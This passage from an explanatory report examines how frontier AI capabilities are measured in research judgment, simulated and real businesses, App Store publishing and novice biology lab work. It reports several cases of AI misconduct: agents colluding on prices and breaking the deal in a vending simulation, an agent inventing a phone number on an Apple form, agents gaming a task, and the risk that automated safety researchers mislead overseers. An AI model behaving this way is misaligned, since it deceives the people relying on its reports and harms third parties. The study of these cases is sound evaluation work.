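Two rejections are weak evidence about how often agents fail. Before the experiments, 12 collaborators gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Even if that estimate was right, both papers would fail 49% of the time. The scores are more informative than the number of rejections, because neither paper came close to acceptance. The collaborators were far too pessimistic about the engineering, as nine of 11 expected an agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve.

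The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own solutions. They also co-authored the evaluation, and some of its leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Kirgis and colleagues disclose these possible biases and have published the reviews so that others can check them.

A more basic limitation is that no human researcher attempted the same questions in six days. The original authors took months and used far more computing power. The study therefore shows that the agents' work fell short of a leading conference's standard, but not that a person would have done better in a week.

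Some of the failures also had little to do with scientific judgment. Both papers ran over the page limit, and both agents left more than half their model budget unspent. Better agent software might fix such mistakes without making an agent better at choosing experiments. More reasoning also helped, since in trial runs without it, the same model wrote papers so poor that Kirgis and colleagues didn't ask the original authors to review them.

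### What AI companies measure

AI companies can observe far more research than outsiders can, but their published figures mostly measure how much of the work AI does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the R&D Automation Index that Anthropic introduced in September 2026. The index rates work from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, and Anthropic says that Claude "leads" the work. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above.

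Anthropic drew on records such as Slack messages and had its own models make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. Even if the ratings are accurate, the index could approach 100% at level 4 without Claude choosing a research problem. Level 5 requires identifying the problem and deciding what to do about it, and Claude hasn't reached that level in any area Anthropic measured.

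OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has a similar gap. It reports that, by the company's own measurements, OpenAI now has an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

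OpenAI used an AI classifier to determine whether each task had succeeded, and excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This is sensible for measuring success on clear tasks, but it probably excludes tasks that depend on judgment more often than others. OpenAI also found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text its agents produced. This is consistent with people still doing the planning, but the share could also be small if agents did it, because a decision takes far fewer words than a program.

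Surveying the staff doesn't solve the problem. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median estimate was that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers an earlier Anthropic report, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

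### Scoring the choice of a next step

Part of scientific judgment becomes scorable if someone has already run the experiment. A tester can describe two ideas, ask a model which worked better, and compare its answer with the recorded result. As with FrontierMath, most of the cost is one-time.

Anthropic has tried something close to this using its researchers' sessions with Claude. It found 129 moments between January and March 2026 when a researcher took a direction that turned out to be a detour. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

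If the two results were independent, the standard error of this 13-point rise would be about six points, so the rise is probably not due to chance alone. Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly, so a score of 51% doesn't mean that Opus 4.5 matched them. The judge also had information about how the researcher's choice had turned out, while nobody had tried the model's suggestion, and an untested idea can look better than one that has visibly failed. This bias affects every model's score, so the increase is more trustworthy than the 51% figure, unless newer models are just better at writing suggestions that Claude rates highly.

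Working out what to do next when a training run keeps crashing is a much smaller decision than choosing a research programme. A test scored against recorded outcomes can show whether a model can predict which method will score higher, but not whether the research question was worth asking.

### Research with a score to improve

Agents do much better when someone else has defined success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as in the main shadow evaluations, work on ten known faults of language models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about 30 minutes and received a score.

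On each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

A model that rises from 0.4 to 0.7 on a benchmark with a maximum score of 1 closes half the gap between its starting score and the maximum. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed on three to five benchmarks, which falls to zero if any benchmark score fails to improve. Methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions didn't count.

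For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running the model for five agents over 48 hours cost $960, at about $4 per agent-hour. One researcher cost up to $1,200, at $150 an hour.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas in response to a score. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's other abilities intact, so the agents had little to beat. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 methods, some of which scored higher by luck. If all 150 were equally good and their scores had random errors with a standard deviation of two points, the highest score would still be about five points too high.

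Luck can't explain everything, though, because the top-scoring methods also improved results for all ten faults on another benchmark that the agents never saw. When a score was available, an experienced researcher's initial idea seemed to add little, since 30 runs that started from one did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

Unlike the agents in the shadow evaluations, these agents could find out within an hour or so whether an idea had worked. But the standards also differed, since beating other people's unrevised ideas is easier than satisfying reviewers at a leading conference. The contrast therefore doesn't prove that the missing score caused the failures.

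The TabPFN paper shows more clearly what a score leaves out. The agent could measure how well an alarm worked, and it found one that beat two published methods on artificially altered data. Nguyen still gave the paper the lowest possible grade because the alarm was essentially a copy of earlier work, used nothing special about the model, and did much worse on real data. The agent could not have learned from an accuracy figure that its method wasn't new.

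### Could judgment hold back automated research?

If judgment limits the automation of AI research, forecasters who rely on coding scores may misjudge when it will speed up other abilities, including dangerous ones. Suppose that judgment takes up a share j of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up, while AI makes everything else s times faster. Research as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

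S = 1 / (j + (1 − j) / s)

If judgment takes 20% of research time and AI makes the rest ten times faster, research speeds up 3.6 times. If AI makes the rest 100 times faster, research speeds up only 4.8 times, and the speedup can never exceed five times however fast the rest becomes. Someone who watched only the tenfold improvement in coding would greatly overestimate how much research had sped up. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

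But even a 4.8-fold acceleration would be enormous. METR criticises Anthropic's risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI research speeds up substantially before AI fully automates it. So weak judgment in AI systems isn't a reason to ignore their coding scores.

Anthropic also argues that judgment may not be much of a limit. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. Most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which AI does well. Anthropic suggests that setting the direction may take less than a tenth of the work. If it takes 5%, the ceiling in the formula rises from five to 20. AI may also eventually acquire research taste, as it did the ability to explain jokes. Kirgis and colleagues concede that the open-ended research they tested may not be essential to faster AI progress.

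Running many small experiments could also replace good judgment. Suppose a researcher with good judgment picks ideas that work 20% of the time, and an agent picks ideas that work 2% of the time. The researcher needs 11 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success, and the agent needs 114. Making 114 attempts is practical if each takes 30 minutes on one processor, but not if each takes weeks on thousands of processors.

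The agent must also recognise success. If its check wrongly passes 5% of the ideas that don't work, 114 attempts produce about 2.3 real successes and 5.6 false ones on average. Telling them apart again takes judgment. Chen and colleagues found a real case of this problem when their agents tried to improve only one benchmark and the resulting methods didn't carry over to other benchmarks.

In AI safety research, wrongly judging a result to be a success could be dangerous. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that this research includes vague tasks that people find hard to supervise. Automated researchers could therefore argue convincingly that a new model is safe while making systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Chen and colleagues add that some safety failures may appear only after agents have worked for days.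 They worry that safety could then improve more slowly than general ability, for which feedback is easier to get.

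## Long-horizon strategy in simulated businesses and real settings

Feedback is even slower for long-horizon strategy, the ability to pursue a goal over weeks or months through many connected decisions. A shopkeeper who cuts prices in March may not know until summer whether the new customers will stay. That single result reflects both skill and luck, such as good weather or a competitor's closure. Each decision also changes the setting. Customers who get one discount will ask for another, so the shopkeeper cannot go back and test higher prices under the same conditions.

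Suppose luck makes the annual profits of equally well-run shops vary with a standard deviation of $10,000, and shops run by a new model earn $5,000 a year more than shops run by an old one. A reliable comparison would then need 64 shops per model, each open for a year, by the rule for persuasion experiments (16 × (10,000 / 5,000)² = 64). Evaluators have instead simulated the business many times, or run a real one once and studied what happened. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI systems, has done both.

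### A simulated year of vending

*Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* describes Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year. The agent starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day and goes bankrupt if it misses ten days of payments. It searches the internet for products, negotiates with suppliers by email and stocks the machine. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day. Some suppliers overcharge or try a bait-and-switch, deliveries can be late, and customers demand refunds. The agent sees only a limited part of its history at any time, so it has to keep notes.

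According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent's score is the money it has at the end of the year, averaged over five runs, so nobody has to judge its strategy. But testing a model is expensive because each run produces 60 to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models write. The agent's instructions set a price of $100 per million tokens it writes. At that price, a run's output would cost $6,000 to $10,000, and writing less could improve the score as much as running the business better.

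With five runs per model, a test can reliably detect only large differences, of about 1.8 standard deviations or more. If final balances varied from run to run with a standard deviation of $2,000, one model would have to earn about $3,600 more than another on average. Averages also hide failed runs. A model that makes $10,000 in four runs and nothing in the fifth has the same average as one that makes $8,000 every time, but most owners would prefer the second.

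In a competitive version of the test, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival vending machines. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in the ordinary version. The comparison is rough, because competition probably lowers profits and no person earned the $63,000, but models still seem to have plenty of room to improve on the test. A score in dollars has no fixed maximum, so it can't saturate the way FrontierMath Tier 4 did.

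The three models could email one another under pseudonyms, and they began coordinating prices after learning that their machines would compete on a busy street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Price-fixing between real competitors is generally illegal, but a score based on money counts the extra profit like any other, so someone monitoring AI for harm would learn more from the emails than from the balances.

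Games could provide more tests of strategy that are cheap to run. Epoch AI suggests testing AI on a series of games of a card game such as Magic: The Gathering, because people get better at a game over many rounds. It thinks the existing evidence on whether AI can improve this way is negative but surprisingly patchy.

### A real shop with difficult customers

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs tried a similar task in the real world, in an experiment called Project Vend. Claudius, an agent running Claude Sonnet 3.7, managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Claudius chose the products, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. People from Andon Labs restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

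The shop lost money. Anthropic reports that Claudius sold metal cubes at a loss and that employees talked it into discounts and free goods. It didn't take up an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online. When an employee questioned giving Anthropic staff a 25% discount, since they made up nearly all the customers, Claudius announced that it would eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. For a while it also told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and it once said it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer.

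Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic had also made sure Claudius could always see what an item had cost, given it better tools for researching prices and keeping track of customers, and told it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic considers that instruction one of the most effective changes. Employees had also begun to tire of pressing for discounts. With so many changes, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the newer models. In a simulation, an evaluator can change only the model.

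One addition was a second agent that acted as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% after it started, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic suspects that the business may have started to make money despite the chief executive.

Claudius remained easy to manipulate. One employee proposed a contract fixing the price of onions for January delivery, and both agents were ready to agree until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Another employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. Claudius accepted the claim and later announced that a member of staff had been elected to run the business. Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test a machine of their own. According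 to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), they got the agent to give away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt.

### What the simulation leaves out

The two tests differ in more than realism.

| | Vending-Bench 2 | Project Vend |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Simulated purchases and refund demands | People who bargain and invent new tricks |
| Repetition | Five runs per model from the same start | One continuous business, which its designers kept changing |
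| Evidence | Final balance | Profits and a record of what the agents did |
| Physical work | None | People deliver goods and fill shelves |

Vending-Bench 2 draws on lessons from real deployments, but a simulation can contain only the difficulties its designers thought of, and few would have thought of onion contracts. Anthropic's employees also changed their methods as Claudius improved, so the shop became a harder test in some ways and an easier one in others. Anthropic concludes that simulations such as Vending-Bench "only get you so far".

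Andon Labs has since moved on to a full-sized shop in San Francisco, Andon Market. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna, an agent powered by Claude, $100,000 and a credit card. Luna also manages two human employees. The founders aim to find out what such an agent can't handle and use the findings to improve benchmarks.

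Luna ordered too many kinds of scented candle and at first scheduled too few people for the weekend rush. By April 2026 the shop had lost about $13,000, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. In September, Slashdot relayed an account of a visitor finding no customers and mounting losses.

These losses are weak evidence about Luna's strategy. New shops often lose money at first, and Andon Labs chose to take on the lease. The rent is about $250 a day, half of what Luna calculated the shop must earn to break even ($500). No human manager has run the same shop with the same budget for comparison.

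A smaller incident may be more informative. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of a policy it had written. Claudius had similarly gone back to offering discounts after announcing that it would stop. An agent that loses track of its own decisions will struggle with almost any long project, even in a favourable market.

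Developers could train agents to run businesses better by using a simulated bank balance as the reward. Anthropic has suggested using reinforcement learning to reward sound business decisions. Such training might quickly raise scores on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, without making agents equally good at refusing real customers who ask for free products.

### The case for open-world evaluations

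*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason for testing agents in real settings. An open-world evaluation usually consists of one or a few tasks that would take a person days or weeks. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and they read the record of its work instead of relying on a single score. The definition is loose, and some of the examples take place in a closed environment. Project Vend is one of ten evaluations the paper surveys in detail.

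Like METR, Kapoor and colleagues warn that benchmarks can overstate ability because developers can train models on the kinds of task that a program can score. Some platforms that run benchmarks are also used for reinforcement learning. Keeping the test questions secret only partly solves this, because developers can still train models on very similar tasks.

Benchmarks can also understate ability. An agent may fail because it meets a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out programs, or a limit on how often it can send requests to a service. A benchmark counts this as a failure even if the agent could have done the rest of the task. Budgets also limit what benchmarks can test. When Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had agents build a C compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, it cost about $20,000. Running hundreds of tasks like that would cost millions of dollars,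 which is too much for a benchmark.

The argument about training is more fundamental than the one about low budgets because it applies to any task with an automatic score. Low budgets are partly a choice, and *FrontierMath Erdős* already allows $300 per problem. Because the errors go in opposite directions and vary by task, a monitor can't correct benchmark scores by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

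Kapoor and colleagues also want to know what agents can do at their best, while benchmarks mostly measure what they do on average. If an agent can do something dangerous today with a large budget and a little help, many people may soon be able to do it cheaply. An average over hundreds of low-budget attempts could hide that early warning.

### An app goes through Apple's review

To run such tests regularly, Kapoor and colleagues set up the CRUX project (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations). In its first experiment, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into the App Store. The researchers deliberately kept the programming easy because they were more interested in whether the agent could handle certificates, a privacy policy, Apple's forms and a review process that it didn't control.

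The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it within about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later. The experiment cost about $1,000. Development and submission cost $25, and almost all the rest went on checking every five minutes whether Apple had replied. Without being prompted, the agent found a cheaper way to check during the wait, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

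The agent made two notable errors. It couldn't find login details the researchers had already given it, and a person had to step in. It also gave Apple an invented phone number instead of asking for a real one, which the researchers discovered only when they later read the logs. They had told the agent they would count avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged it to make up the number.

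People intervened five times, but the researchers attribute four of these to Apple's rules or a software crash. They also spent about eight hours setting up the agent and did two practice runs. A spammer would need to do this only once before submitting many apps, so the researchers warned Apple four weeks before publishing.

The agent spent most of the ten days waiting. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the experiment didn't test how the agent would respond to a rejection. A rejection would have been a better test of strategy, because the agent would have had to work out what the reviewers wanted and change its plan.

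The researchers planned further rounds on AI research, AI governance, complex software and physical tasks. Kirgis and colleagues' evaluation of agents on AI research followed in July 2026, and experts rejected both of the agents' papers.

### How much can one run prove?

With a 95% confidence interval, one success in one attempt is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%, and one failure with anything from 0% to 97.5%. If the agent had published ten apps in ten attempts, the lower limit would rise to 69%, but the ten attempts would have cost about $10,000 at the first run's price.

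The single app therefore shows that publication with very little help is possible, but it provides almost no evidence of how often it would happen. That can be enough to warn about spam, since a spammer can tolerate many failures, but it isn't enough to measure a trend. Kapoor and colleagues accept that open-world evaluations can't reliably rank agents, because one agent's results may vary more between runs than the results of two agents differ. Measuring how fast strategic ability is growing still requires repeated tests.

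Repeating a test in the real world is difficult too. Apple may change its rules, and later agents can look up advice that has since appeared online, including descriptions of the experiment. A higher success rate next year could therefore reflect better agents or better online advice. The CRUX team published its logs, so outsiders can check the analysis, but they can't tell from the logs whether the agent would succeed again.

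Human help can determine whether an agent succeeds. In one of the ten surveyed evaluations, researchers asked two agents to train a small model to work as a general-purpose computer. Both produced solutions that gamed the task when left alone, but Claude Code succeeded with human guidance. Kapoor and colleagues recommend recording when, why and how people step in, but someone must still decide which obstacles are incidental. They acknowledge that attributing the crash to infrastructure was a judgment call. In Project Vend, the people who stopped the onion contract were arguably doing part of the manager's job.

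Evaluators could also reintroduce streetlight bias through their choice of tasks. Of the ten evaluations in the survey, six consist of writing software or training models. Some of these had ready-made tests, and Carlini's compiler passed 99% of one standard test suite. But people disagreed about whether it was impressive, because it was remarkable for an agent but fell well short of a professional compiler. Kapoor and colleagues call their survey incomplete, and programmers may be the people most likely to try such experiments. Still, moving from benchmarks to open-world evaluations doesn't guarantee a better balance of domains. Evaluators could reduce the bias by listing possible harms and choosing tasks from that list before they know whether agents can do them.

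### Borrowing judges who already exist

Expert judgment is one of the main expenses of open-world evaluation. Borrowing existing judges, as Epoch AI suggests, would reduce this cost and provide a human standard for comparison, which Project Vend lacked.

CRUX's first experiment used outside judges in this way, because Apple's reviewers decided whether the agent had succeeded. But they approved an app with a sound switch that did nothing, a badly formatted screenshot in its listing and a false phone number on its form. Outside judges apply their own standard, and Apple's is whether an app is acceptable for its store, which is a much lower standard than being well made.

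A monitor who counts prizes can miss large improvements in AI capabilities. If a conference gives its best-paper award to one paper in a thousand, AI-written papers could improve from hopeless to very good without winning anything. Reviewers' scores would show the improvement earlier, although the NeurIPS experiments suggest that these scores would be noisy.

These institutions also have limited time for review. The CRUX team ended its practice runs before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers. If agents start submitting large numbers of papers or apps, the institutions may tighten their rules, and acceptance rates would no longer be comparable from year to year.

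Lenders and investors are the obvious existing judges of business strategy. Luna has already applied for a loan, according to bzh.life. A lender could judge a business plan within weeks instead of after a year of trading, and would have its own money at stake. But it would be judging a forecast, and an agent that writes persuasive plans may still forget them later.

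## Physical laboratory skill in written tests and in a randomized trial

An AI system can get physical work done without a body, as when Claudius relied on people to restock its shelves in Project Vend. Physical skill can therefore mean either how well a robot handles objects or how well people do physical work when AI advises them. Assessments of biological risk depend mostly on the second, because a central worry is that a chatbot could help someone with little training make a dangerous virus. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better people with AI help perform than people without it.

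To measure uplift in laboratory work directly, researchers have to put novices in a laboratory and wait for the results. Most of the evidence comes from written tests instead.

### Written tests of laboratory knowledge

The non-profit SecureBio developed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes it as 322 tricky questions about troubleshooting. Troubleshooting means working out why an experiment failed and how to make the next one work. SecureBio gave portions of the test to about three dozen leading experts, who averaged 22%.

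Models passed that level some time ago. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). By May 2026, the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists. In November, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) placed Beam among the best performers on the test, but only on the 107 text-only questions out of 279 in that version.

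The scoring understates the experts' accuracy. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it identifies every correct one. Suppose a question has six statements and mistakes are independent. An expert who judges each statement correctly 78% of the time would get the whole question right about 22% of the time (0.78⁶). A model that scores 58% would need to be right about 91% of the statements. The model would therefore make fewer than half as many errors per statement as the expert, which is a large advantage but smaller than the scores of 58% and 22% suggest.

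*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices could use this knowledge. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, sometimes with language models and sometimes with only the internet. They averaged 5.1% on the VCT without models and 27.7% with them, above the experts' 22.2%. Across all the tests in the study, including programming tasks that other novices did, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. Accuracy was therefore between three and four times as high with models. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

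Novices using models often did worse than the models did alone. On a molecular biology test, novices with models scored 25.3%, while a model alone scored 49.2%. Some of the difference may come from novices choosing weaker models, but they evidently missed a good deal of the help available to them, even on a test that involved no laboratory work.

Newer written tests are closer to daily laboratory work. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from real laboratory records, gave AI agents the evidence available at the time, and asked them what to do next. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8% of the scoring criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided. The agents interpreted past experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they had failed to apply. The results include no human score for comparison. OpenAI's *Measuring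 how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a 100-task test on raw experimental data, because existing tests built on images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. But no written test can establish whether a person who follows a model's advice will succeed in the laboratory.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind. Earlier hands-on studies were rare, and they either had no more than about ten participants or were short. The research non-profit Active Site ran the new trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025.

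The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. Everyone had a four-hour introduction to language models before being assigned to a group, then up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions.

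The five tasks together represented the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, though participants worked only with low-risk materials. They had the equipment and a list of supplies but no instructions or human guidance, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who checked the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The researchers had decided in advance to judge the trial mainly by how many people completed all three core tasks. Four people in the language-model group and five in the internet group did so. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for the individual tasks.

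| Task | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The difference on the cell task comes closest, and it is significant when the analysis is limited to the 128 people who attended nearly every session. But people chose whether to keep attending, so the two groups of regular attenders may no longer be comparable, which weakens this evidence.

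The result surprised most of those who had tried to predict it. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Their median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the language-model group would complete the core tasks. The virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%.

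### What nine completions can show

The trial does not rule out a large effect of the models in either direction. The language-model group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Given the internet group's rate of 6.6%, language models could have reduced success to under 2% or raised it to about 17%.

The interval is so wide because only nine people finished. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is approximately

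√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) ≈ 0.65

Nearly all of this imprecision comes from the small number of people who finished, 4 in one group and 5 in the other. The group sizes, 77 and 76, hardly affect it, so a larger trial would be more precise only because more people would finish. If three more people in the language-model group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.38 instead of 0.79, and the headline result would have been a possible benefit.

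Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. They calculate that, at the low rate they observed, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the sample-size rule for persuasion experiments, reliably detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take more than 300 people per group.

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that language models multiply the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the true effect is positive. A modest benefit is therefore the best guess, but no benefit remains plausible, and a fivefold increase is very unlikely for mid-2025 language models used in this way.

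The researchers also divided four of the tasks into smaller steps. On 21 of the 22 steps they monitored, the language-model group had a higher completion rate than the control group. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the steps aren't independent: someone who gets an early advantage tends to carry it into later steps. Active Site also acknowledges that smaller tasks make differences easier to detect, but success at them is a less direct sign of whether someone could do the whole job. Measuring these steps is therefore a small-scale form of streetlight bias, even within an expensive trial.

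### Two readings of the gap

Written tests may exaggerate the danger. Experts write the questions in technical language and include the relevant details, while a novice may not know which details matter or recognise a wrong answer. Participants in both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. Those who used the models more didn't do better at the cell task, but this is hard to interpret because people who were struggling may have asked for more help.

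The work in the trial was also easier than a real attacker's would be, because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the tasks into one project. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), an interview with the researcher Steph Guerra, describes getting information from a model as one small step on a long path to an attack. Guerra says it is very hard to test the risk from end to end, so researchers rely on snapshots of parts of it.

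The other reading is that the trial understates what people could do with current models or better training. Participants could use models only during their sessions, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image, though they could have shown a model a failed experiment. Months of practice with the models or software designed for laboratory work might have helped.

The best evidence for this reading comes from *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis of the trial by researchers at SecureBio and RAND. In the DNA task, participants first had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set. The original analysis counted 56 people in the language-model group as having requested the right pieces. Only 12 completed the task, so most of the failures seemed to happen at the bench. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used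 the wrong ones. According to their notebooks, only 29 people made a final attempt that could have worked.

The success rate in the laboratory may therefore have been as high as 12 out of 29 (41%) rather than 12 out of 56 (21%). Language models had often given wrong advice about the choice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. The researchers expect that a new trial could find more uplift.

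The 41% is an upper estimate, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work. The reanalysis is also biased toward what is easy to score, since Rodriguez and colleagues picked this step partly because it takes place entirely on a computer and its outcome was relatively easy to verify. The reanalysis shows that newer models could remove one obstacle, but not how many more people would then finish.

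SecureBio's Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) also argue, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on inexperience as a protection, because some forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this. Hong and colleagues had expected the cell task to be hard without a teacher, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. Most people in both groups failed the other core tasks, so the protection seems to vary greatly from one skill to another.

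Both readings can be partly right. High test scores led forecasters to expect too much of novices in 2025, and the trial's results may not hold for novices in late 2026. To separate the two explanations, researchers could run another trial with current models and give half of the language-model group much more training in using them.

### Results that arrive after the models have changed

As of November 2026, no laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published. The 2025 trial ended on August 22, 2025, and its results appeared nearly six months later. Participants received GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before. By the time the results were published, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5. The reanalysis that helps explain the result did not appear until November 2026.

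The delay is due more to a shortage of people who could organise the trial than to money. Four organisers worked on it for more than a year. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR, puts its cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, an older written test unrelated to LabBench.

Written tests are still easier to repeat for each new model, but METR's author points out that this advantage now matters less. These tests were most useful when models did worse than experts, because a low score helped to rule out serious risk. Once models outperform experts, a higher score can't help rule out serious risk or show how much risk there is.

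The METR author proposes a trial at least every six months, testing several models together, with written tests in between. If a trial found a large effect, companies could tighten the safeguards on models they had already released. Later tightening wouldn't work for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The trials would also leave out teams of experts, who may pose a different risk. Experts are harder to recruit than novices, and success at original research is harder to define than success at an established procedure.

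After learning the 2025 result, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked them to imagine a 2026 trial in which 25% of the language-model group and 5% of the internet group completed the core tasks. That raised the median to 0.7%. But they didn't expect a result that high. Their median forecast for the language-model group in a 2026 repeat was 7%.

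### Precaution in place of evidence

Developers have had to decide on safeguards without waiting for laboratory trials. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3, a set of stricter protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological or similar weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that the model could do this, but could no longer rule it out. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's own trials with novices contributed to the decision. The trials had shown notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, but such studies were small, with as few as eight to ten participants.

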